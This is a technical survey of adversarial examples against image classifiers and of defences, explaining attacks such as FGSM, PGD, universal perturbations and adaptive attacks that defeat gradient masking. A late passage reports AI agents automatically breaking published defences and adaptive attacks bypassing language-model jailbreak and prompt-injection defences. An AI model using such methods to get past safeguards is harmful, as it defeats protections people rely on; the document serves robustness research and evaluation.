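# Gradient regularisation, gradient-adversarial training and perturbation rectifying networks as defences against adversarial examples

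## Adversarial examples and the three defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, and the altered version looks the same to a person, but an image classifier that recognised the original assigns it to another class, often with high confidence. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first finding this weakness in deep neural networks. Gradient regularisation, gradient-adversarial training and perturbation rectifying networks are three of the many defences that researchers have proposed since.

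### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

An image x is a list of pixel values. A classifier turns that list into a probability for each class, and its predicted label, k(x), is the class with the highest probability. These probabilities depend on the classifier's weights, θ, which training adjusts. Training uses a loss, J(θ, x, y), to measure error, where y is the correct label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For example, the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

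Ordinary training calculates how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Continuing the same calculation back to the input gives the input gradient ∇ₓJ. It has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. An attacker can use this gradient to change the image in a way that increases the loss, while leaving the network fixed.

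With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, and a norm in which to measure the change. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

Perturbation budgets are easy to confuse because pixel values are given on two scales. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many programs divide by 255 first. An L∞ budget of 8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale lets every value change by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so a mid-grey 0.500 can end up anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531. A budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale is slightly larger, about 0.039 on the 0 to 1 scale.

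The L2 and L∞ norms also allow different perturbations. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change every value by about 2.3/255, or a single value by half its range. Changing every value by 8/255, the most the L∞ budget permits, produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.7.

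### One gradient step, and then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues devised, needs a single input gradient:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The attacker adds r to the image, which moves each pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, this would raise it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and no other change within the L∞ budget could raise it more.

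That sum explains how invisible changes can have large effects. Suppose the loss on a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 and every entry of the input gradient has size 0.01. Each pixel value contributes only 0.01 × 8/255, but the 3,072 contributions add up to 0.96. The loss rises to 1.06, and the probability of the correct class falls from about 90% to 35%. Random noise of the same strength would typically change the loss by only about 0.02, because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because modern networks behave too much like linear functions and images have very many dimensions.

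Miyato and colleagues introduced an L2 version of FGSM. It moves the input along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, and raises the loss by roughly ε times the gradient's L2 norm. In both versions, a smaller input gradient means a smaller increase in loss, at least while the linear approximation holds.

It holds only nearby, and this is the weakness of taking one big step. The loss surface bends, so the direction that was best at the start may be poor by the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

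xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here x₀ is the clean image, α is the step size, and Clip moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to that limit. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this procedure as the basic iterative method. Akhtar and Mian record that Madry and colleagues then pointed out that it is the L∞ form of PGD, a standard optimisation method. Kurakin's version uses steps of one level on the 0 to 255 scale and sets the number of steps at the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8 that makes ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the limit. Later users often start from a random point within ε of the clean image and run PGD several times. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps.

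### What the attacker knows

A norm and a budget are only part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model and its defence. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the weights, and can compute input gradients directly. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks.

In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's weights. Some attackers send the model many trial images and observe its outputs. Su and colleagues did this with an evolutionary search that changed one pixel per image and used only the output probabilities; Akhtar and Mian report that it fooled three networks on 70.97% of the test images. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute network, runs a white-box attack on it without querying the target, and then gives the result to the target. Transfer attacks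 work because different networks tend to share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that perturbations computed for one network fooled others.

A defence that withstands only black-box attacks relies on secrecy. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Adaptive attacks are especially important for testing defences that alter gradients. Such a defence can make the gradients useless to PGD while adversarial examples still exist close to the original input, which is called gradient masking.

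### One pattern for every image

FGSM and PGD produce a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern, v, that fools a classifier when added to most images. Two conditions define it:

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ δ, with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

The probability is taken over images x drawn from the kind of data the classifier handles. The pattern v must change the label on at least a share δ of these images, and its size in the chosen norm must not exceed ξ. The fooling ratio is the share of images whose label changes. If v changes 800 predictions out of 1,000, the fooling ratio is 80%. Changed labels count whether or not the original label was correct, so the fooling ratio need not equal 100% minus the classifier's accuracy under attack.

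Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) showed that such patterns exist and gave a way to compute them, with ξ = 10 on the 0 to 255 scale as their usual L∞ budget. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, set the procedure out in full. It needs the classifier and a collection of sample images, and runs as follows:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image xᵢ. If adding v already changes its label, leave v alone and move on.
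3. Otherwise find the smallest extra change, r, that pushes xᵢ + v over the classifier's decision boundary (the border in image space where the predicted label switches).
4. Replace v with v + r. If the new v is too large, project it back to size ξ. For the L∞ norm that means clipping each entry to between −ξ and ξ.
5. Once through all the images, measure the fooling ratio on them. If it is below δ, go round again.

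The projection in step 4 can undo some earlier successes, which is one reason to repeat the steps. The procedure finds one of many patterns that would work, not necessarily the strongest.

Chaubey and colleagues relay an explanation from Moosavi-Dezfooli's group for why such patterns exist. Although nothing forces the boundaries nearest to different images to lie in similar directions, the directions that cross them are correlated, and a subspace of few dimensions captures most of these directions. Universal patterns also carry over well between networks. They are convenient for an attacker because all the computation happens beforehand, and the attack itself only requires adding the pattern to an image. The repetition might also help a defender, since a second network might learn to recognise and remove the pattern.

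### Adversarial training, the standard of comparison

The defence that has held up best is also the most direct. Adversarial training attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ [ maximum over ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε of J(θ, xᵢ + r, yᵢ) ]

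The inner maximum corresponds to the worst perturbation of each training image within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so a few steps of PGD are used to approximate it. The outer minimum is ordinary training, applied to the perturbed images. Adversarial examples become less effective as the weights change, so the attack has to be run again each time. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that this method takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an undefended network.

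Researchers compare the results by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The usual attack is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the usual public leaderboard is RobustBench. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking uses an L∞ budget of 8/255. It also ranks models on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at 4/255.

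| Test and budget | Model | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* |
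| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse with Swin-L, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench* |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Vision transformer with a billion weights, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

Every defended model in the table uses adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, was trained with 300 million synthetic images. The 2025 transformer scores higher but is not on that leaderboard. The billion-weight ImageNet model, trained using images from a web collection of more than a billion, is not on it either. Progress on the leaderboard has slowed, and Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024.

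MeanSparse modifies a trained network by adding an operation that damps small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-10 it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adjusted to get gradients past the added operation lowered the score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second. Its ImageNet score of 62.12% is an AutoAttack result, so it may also be a little too high.

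*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper on attacks against deployed image-and-text models, lists three well-known drawbacks of adversarial training: it scales poorly with model size, it does not transfer to other threat models, and it lowers accuracy on clean images. The first two look less absolute after the work of Wang and colleagues. Their largest model, trained only against L∞ attacks, kept 70.4% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2 and 46.7% when the limit applied to the sum of all the pixel changes, so its protection extended to other kinds of attack, but unevenly. The loss of clean accuracy persists: Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a closely related design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

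A defence that needs less computation or loses less clean accuracy would still be useful. But it has to be tested against the same attacks at the same budget, and on CIFAR-10 the best accuracy under those attacks is now close to 75%.

### Where the three defences intervene

Gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of the input gradient, so the network learns to classify correctly while keeping its loss from changing quickly as the pixels change. The reasoning comes from FGSM, where the damage is roughly ε times the size of the gradient, so shrinking the gradient should reduce the damage.

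A different family of methods with nearly the same name penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to improve generalisation, meaning accuracy on new, unaltered images. These methods favour solutions where a small change to the weights makes little difference. The output of such a network can still change sharply when the pixels change slightly, so success with a weight-gradient penalty is no evidence of resistance to adversarial examples.

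Gradient-adversarial training changes the training signal by adding a second network that learns to classify the main network's gradients. The main network learns to produce gradients that the second network cannot classify, which should remove information that an attacker could use. "Adversarial" refers to this contest between the networks. The method is not a form of adversarial training and does not need to generate adversarial examples.

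A perturbation rectifying network cleans each image before it reaches the classifier, which stays unchanged. The network is trained on images with universal perturbations added, and its target is the label the classifier would have given the clean image. Even a perfect rectifier would therefore preserve the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

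## How an adaptive attacker tests a defence

One working attack shows that a defence can fail, but showing that it cannot fail requires ruling out every attack the threat model allows, including those not yet invented. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out this asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and argued that anyone who proposes a defence must also attempt an adaptive attack on it. They define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence has been completely specified and restricted only by the threat model.

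A defence that works well against an attacker who does not know about it can fail against one who does. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports an example with AI agents that read web-shop pages as images and transform each image first. When the attacker was unaware of this step, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added random noise. When the attacker knew about it, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1% respectively. The defences were identical in both tests, so most of the protection had depended on the attacker not knowing about them.

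Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some details secret, but they would grant any credible attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and query access to the model. If the defence uses randomness, a white-box attacker knows how it makes random choices but not their outcomes. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation. If attacks succeed equally often on two networks but take one second on the first and ten on the second, the second is no more robust.

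### How gradients become useless

Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defences cause gradient masking and leave PGD without a useful direction to follow.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. The derivative is zero at both values because the encoding stays the same until the pixel value passes 0.7, when another digit flips. The defence had a reported robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0%.

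Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. One defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one arrangement did not fit the next. The strongest attack its developers tried left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% with an attack that averaged over the random choices.

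Vanishing and exploding gradients usually arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in. PixelDefend does this to replace a suspicious image with a more probable one nearby. Differentiating through all the repetitions is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, so the gradient can shrink towards zero or become extremely large. An attack that avoided this long calculation reduced PixelDefend's robust accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%.

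These cases come from a survey of nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially. Neither of the other two, Madry and colleagues' adversarial training and a close relative of it, proved less robust than claimed.

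Athalye and colleagues call the masking in the seven defences "obfuscated gradients" because the defences' design causes it. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, without any unusual component that an attacker could notice. Gradient regularisation and gradient-adversarial training are obvious candidates for this learned masking, since both shape the gradients directly.

### Warning signs

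Masking often shows up in a defence's own test results. The signs share a logic: extra options cannot weaken the best available attack. If results get worse when the attacker has more options, the attack is using them badly, and the accuracy it leaves standing proves little. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- One-step attacks beat iterated ones. PGD can correct its direction as it goes, so it should do at least as well as FGSM. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local peak of the loss.
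- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. An attacker who has the weights could always ignore them and run the black-box attack. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed this sign: accuracy was 80% under its authors' white-box attack but 67% under adversarial examples transferred from another network.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero. A budget of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale is already enough to turn every image into the same flat grey, after which a classifier can only guess.
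- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Trying 100,000 random points within the budget is a crude method, and a working gradient should beat it.
- A larger budget does not produce more successes. Every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one.

Software can now run some of these checks. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing framework that screens models before the main attacks, using a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. Passing such checks does not prove that a defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a longer checklist of common evaluation mistakes, but warns that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that completely ineffective defences could satisfy all of them.

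### What the attacker adapts

By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested with some kind of adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, without needing new techniques. In many cases, the original evaluators had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what the new defence required.

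**Components that block the gradient.** Suppose a defence passes each image through a cleaning step g before the classifier. The chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by the derivative of g, and if that derivative is zero, so is the product. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real g on the image but uses a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. A cleaning step is supposed to leave images nearly unchanged, so the simplest stand-in is to pretend that g does nothing:

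∇ₓJ(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤJ(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

A defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth turns 0.53 into 0.5, and the true derivative of the rounding there is zero. BPDA instead uses the classifier's gradient at 0.5. If that gradient shows that the loss rises with the pixel value, the attacker raises the original 0.53 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The attacker has then changed the pixel by 0.03, within a budget of 8/255, but the classifier's input has changed by 0.1. The attacker has to keep the real g in the forward calculation, because Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in there too made the attack far weaker or useless. A cleaning step that is an ordinary neural network, such as a perturbation rectifying network, normally needs no stand-in because the attacker can differentiate through it.

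**Randomness.** Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the gradient for one random draw with an average over n draws:

∇ₓ E[J(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJᵢ(x)

Here Jᵢ is the loss under the i-th draw. Tramèr and colleagues used EOT on ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. BPDA alone reduced the standard version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35% at 8/255, and averaging 40 draws at every step reduced it to 15%. For an adversarially trained version, the figures were 50% and 32%. The same architecture keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst perturbations.

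An attack on a random defence must average over the randomness in each gradient calculation. Another such defence, which mixes each input with other images, was originally tested by running several separate attacks and averaging the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at roughly 57%. When Tramèr and colleagues included the mixing in each gradient calculation, accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same network with no mixing.

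Averaging gradients also helps an attacker against some defences that contain no randomness. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image to recover the overall slope of the loss. Accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0% for the plain network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

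An attack maximises a loss as a substitute for the attacker's actual goal. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser may produce a perturbation that fails. This happens most easily when the defence includes a detector, because the attacker then has to fool both the classifier and the detector.

One defence pairs a classifier with a separate detector for each class, and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The original attack on this defence first fooled the classifier, then raised detector scores for wrong classes in general. But if the classifier predicts "dog", raising the truck detector's score does not help the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a target class, fooled the classifier into predicting it, and then raised the score of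 that class's detector. Trying every wrong class in turn cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had initially expected the defence to hold because it was simple, the original tests were sensible, and nothing suggested masked gradients.

Another detector adds noise to an image and watches how the classifier's scores react. Ordinary PGD produces examples with suspiciously high confidence, while attacks that seek the smallest possible change stop so close to the decision boundary that noise tips them back. Both kinds are easy to catch. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a clean image xₜ from another class and made the classifier's scores z for the altered image x′ match it:

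minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

The original paper reported a detection rate of 71.4% at 8/255. The score-matching attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its examples. Adding EOT to this objective reduced detection to 0%. EOT had achieved little with the usual PGD loss, so the attacker had to change the objective as well as average over the noise.

### AutoAttack

Designing an attack like these takes expertise and a lot of time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a test meant for anyone to run without tuning. It combines two new versions of PGD with two existing attacks, and a model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail.

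Both versions of PGD adjust their step size automatically, which removes a common cause of weak tests. They begin with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints (with 100 steps, the first two come at steps 22 and 41), they halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled and the step size has not recently been reduced. They then restart from the best point so far.

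The two versions differ in their loss. APGD-CE uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero when the classifier is very confident. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. If the logits are 10 for the correct class and 6 and 2 for the others, the correct class has a probability of about 98%, and the loss has a usable gradient. If a designer multiplies all the logits by 100, every prediction stays the same, but the probability becomes so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero. PGD then cannot update the input, even though the network is no safer.

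APGD-DLR avoids this with the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max of the other logits) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, DLR is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 100 does not change it. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

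FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, rather than the highest loss within a budget. It uses the gradients of the logits and can succeed on some networks where gradient masking makes PGD fail. Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses random search and up to 5,000 queries per image. It needs no gradients, so masking them does not protect against it.

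Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results show why the mixture is useful. The budget is 8/255 for the first two rows and 0.031, almost the same, for the others. The first column gives accuracy on clean images, the middle columns give robust accuracy under each attack, and the last column gives the figure from the defence's own authors.

| Defended network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
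|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-winners-take-all, 2020 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

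On Madry and colleagues' network, the three gradient attacks nearly agree and the black-box attack, Square Attack, is weaker, as expected. On Pang and colleagues' network, APGD-CE almost completely fails, while APGD-DLR fools the classifier on every image. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB fails and Square Attack is the strongest of the four, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Accuracy under the combined attacks can be lower than under any single attack because different attacks succeed on different images.

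Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, covering several datasets and perturbation budgets. All but one had lower robust accuracy than reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The exception, a defence based on local linearity, scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its original evaluation had already used PGD with 180 restarts. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step. All nine results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

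### What a fixed set of attacks cannot show

An AutoAttack score is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because images that withstand its four attacks may still be vulnerable to others. The k-winners-take-all defence shows that this limit can be far too high. AutoAttack left it with 18.50% robust accuracy, while the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16% on an adversarially trained network of the same type, though perhaps not the same trained copy. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

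A set of attacks can improve on existing sets even if it isn't tailored to the defence. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) wrote a program that builds a set by repeatedly adding the attack that brings the most new successes per extra step. They built two sets using ordinary adversarially trained models and ran them unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences. The sets did at least as well as existing ones on all but one defence, and on 29 they gave a lower robust accuracy than any previously reported.

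AutoAttack's objectives are also fixed. None of its four attacks includes a term for evading a separate detector, and a defence can misdirect them. One such defence adds dummy classes to the network as a harmless destination for attacked images. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) proposes an attack that takes those classes into account.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench. Newer proposals mostly extend the same approach. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) tests with several minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest successful perturbation. Such attacks can show how accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows, whereas a test at 8/255 measures it at only one budget.

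### Automated attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own analysis. AI agents have since begun to do some of that analysis. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, from published defences to measure how well agents do this. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 211 varied defences with public code, but could not get most of them to work after a few hours of effort, often because the code relied on outdated software. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course for comparison.

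An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy on these images falls below half of its clean accuracy. A careful case study would use a stricter standard, and they caution that an individual success is not a definitive break because they may have run the defence with poor settings.

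Their agent had to get the defence running, make it differentiable, try FGSM to check that the gradient was useful, and then extend the attack to PGD. In the March 2025 preprint, the best model on real code was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got 31 of the 51 defences running, made 22 differentiable, completed FGSM on 13 and broke 11. Old code was a serious obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Masked gradients were another obstacle. When the gradient was useless for the attack, the agent never found the right fix, which is the part of the job that Tramèr and colleagues had thought could not be automated.

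The scores rose within months. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a combination of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of the simplified ones, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures probably understate what an agent could do today. The attacks were also cheap, at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the preprint.

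Stronger adaptive attacks have also bypassed language-model defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads), as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second*. *Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that designs such attacks itself. It outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mainly by recombining ideas from them.

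## Penalising the input gradient during training

Gradient regularisation is older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, used it to help character-recognition networks do better on new data. They added a term to the training loss that grows when small changes in the input cause large changes in the output. This term depends on derivatives, which are normally computed by backpropagation, working backwards from the loss through each layer. Training then has to backpropagate through that computation too, so Drucker and Le Cun called the method double backpropagation.

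Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived the method as a defence. Other researchers had mentioned the possibility, but Ross and Doshi-Velez knew of no published test. For each training image they minimise

J(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)‖₂²

J is the cross-entropy loss, whereas Drucker and Le Cun had used a squared error. The penalty weight λ controls the trade-off between a low loss and a small gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez also expected smoother input gradients to be easier for people to read as explanations of a network's decisions.

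### The worst change within a budget

Write g for the input gradient and d for the number of pixel values. For a small change r, the loss is close to a straight-line function of the pixels:

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g_d·r_d

The attacker wants the r that makes the added sum largest. Under an L∞ budget, each term can contribute at most ε|gᵢ|. The FGSM step reaches that maximum in every term, so the total is ε times the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Under an L2 budget, the L2 version of FGSM is best, and the total is ε times the gradient's L2 norm. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes only the pixel value with the largest absolute derivative, using the whole budget.

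All three cases follow one rule, which Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use as the starting point of their analysis:

maximum over ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε of g · r = ε · ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. When p is infinite, q is 1, so a defender who expects L∞ attacks should penalise the L1 norm of the gradient. The L2 penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez corresponds to L2 attacks.

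A logistic classifier with two input pixels is enough to check the approximation. If its weights are w, it gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) for input x. For true label y, the margin m = y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). With weights (3, −1), input (1, 1) and label +1, the margin is 3 − 1 = 2 and the loss is 0.127. The input gradient is −w times the probability of the wrong label, 0.119, which gives (−0.358, 0.119), with an L1 norm of 0.477.

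At an L∞ budget of 0.1, the rule predicts that the loss will rise by 0.048. The actual attack moves the input to (0.9, 1.1), which cuts the margin to 1.6 and raises the loss by 0.057, to 0.184. The prediction is about 16% too low because the loss rises faster as the margin shrinks.

In practice, the choice between the L1 and L2 norms may matter less than the derivation suggests. If the entries of the gradient behave like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size, the two norms are proportional for images of a given size, so reducing one reduces the other. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the norms were almost exactly proportional in their CIFAR-10 networks. The two penalties still need different weights, because the L1 norm is much larger.

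### One-step adversarial training as a gradient penalty

The same expansion connects the penalty to adversarial training. Suppose that a training program attacks each image with one FGSM step and averages the loss on the clean and attacked versions. To first order,

½J(x) + ½J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + (ε/2) · ‖g‖₁

One-step adversarial training is therefore approximately an L1 gradient penalty with weight ε/2. In the two-pixel example, the average of the two losses is 0.155 and the penalised loss is 0.151. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the general version for any norm and its dual. The approximation worsens as ε grows, because adversarial training uses the real loss at the attacked image, while the penalty uses only the slope at the clean one.

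This derivation gives the norm itself, but double backpropagation usually penalises its square. The derivative of ‖g‖² is 2‖g‖ times the derivative of ‖g‖, so squaring weights an image with a gradient norm of 1 ten times as heavily as an image with a norm of 0.1.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, show that the squared penalty corresponds to a different attacker, who may make a change of any size s but has s²/(2δ) subtracted from the gain. To first order, the net gain is s‖g‖ − s²/(2δ), which is largest at s = δ‖g‖ and then equals (δ/2)‖g‖². This attacker makes a larger change where the loss is steeper, so the damage grows with the square of the gradient norm. They prefer this attacker because a fixed budget excludes adversarial examples just outside it.

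### Why larger images have larger gradients

An L∞ attacker can change every pixel value by up to ε, so the attack can increase the loss by roughly ε × d × the typical size of a gradient entry, where d is the number of pixel values. To keep this increase constant as images grow, the entries would have to shrink in proportion to 1/d.

Before training a standard network, programmers usually give each weight a random value with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its neuron, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. If a neuron is connected to all d pixel values of an image, its weights have a typical size of 1/√d. An attacker who changes each pixel value by ε can therefore change the neuron's output by about ε × d × 1/√d, or ε√d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d, but they had not allowed for weights that shrink as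 inputs are added.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d result for untrained networks of fully connected or convolutional layers, almost regardless of their layout. The networks must use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The proof assumes that ReLU switches off half of each neuron's inputs, independently of the weights. It also assumes that the weights have mean zero and the usual variance, are independent between layers, and are uncorrelated within a neuron. The proof does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

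Training breaks these assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, although accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Stronger PGD adversarial training reduced the growth and eventually stopped it, but clean accuracy began to fall at about the strength that stopped it.

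For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, d is 150,528 and √d is seven times its value for CIFAR-10. A gradient penalty therefore has more to counteract on larger images. Starting from smaller weights would not solve this, because the signal would fade before it reached the end of a deep network. However, on a 12-class selection of ImageNet, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability by training with PGD on the original 256-pixel images than on shrunken copies.

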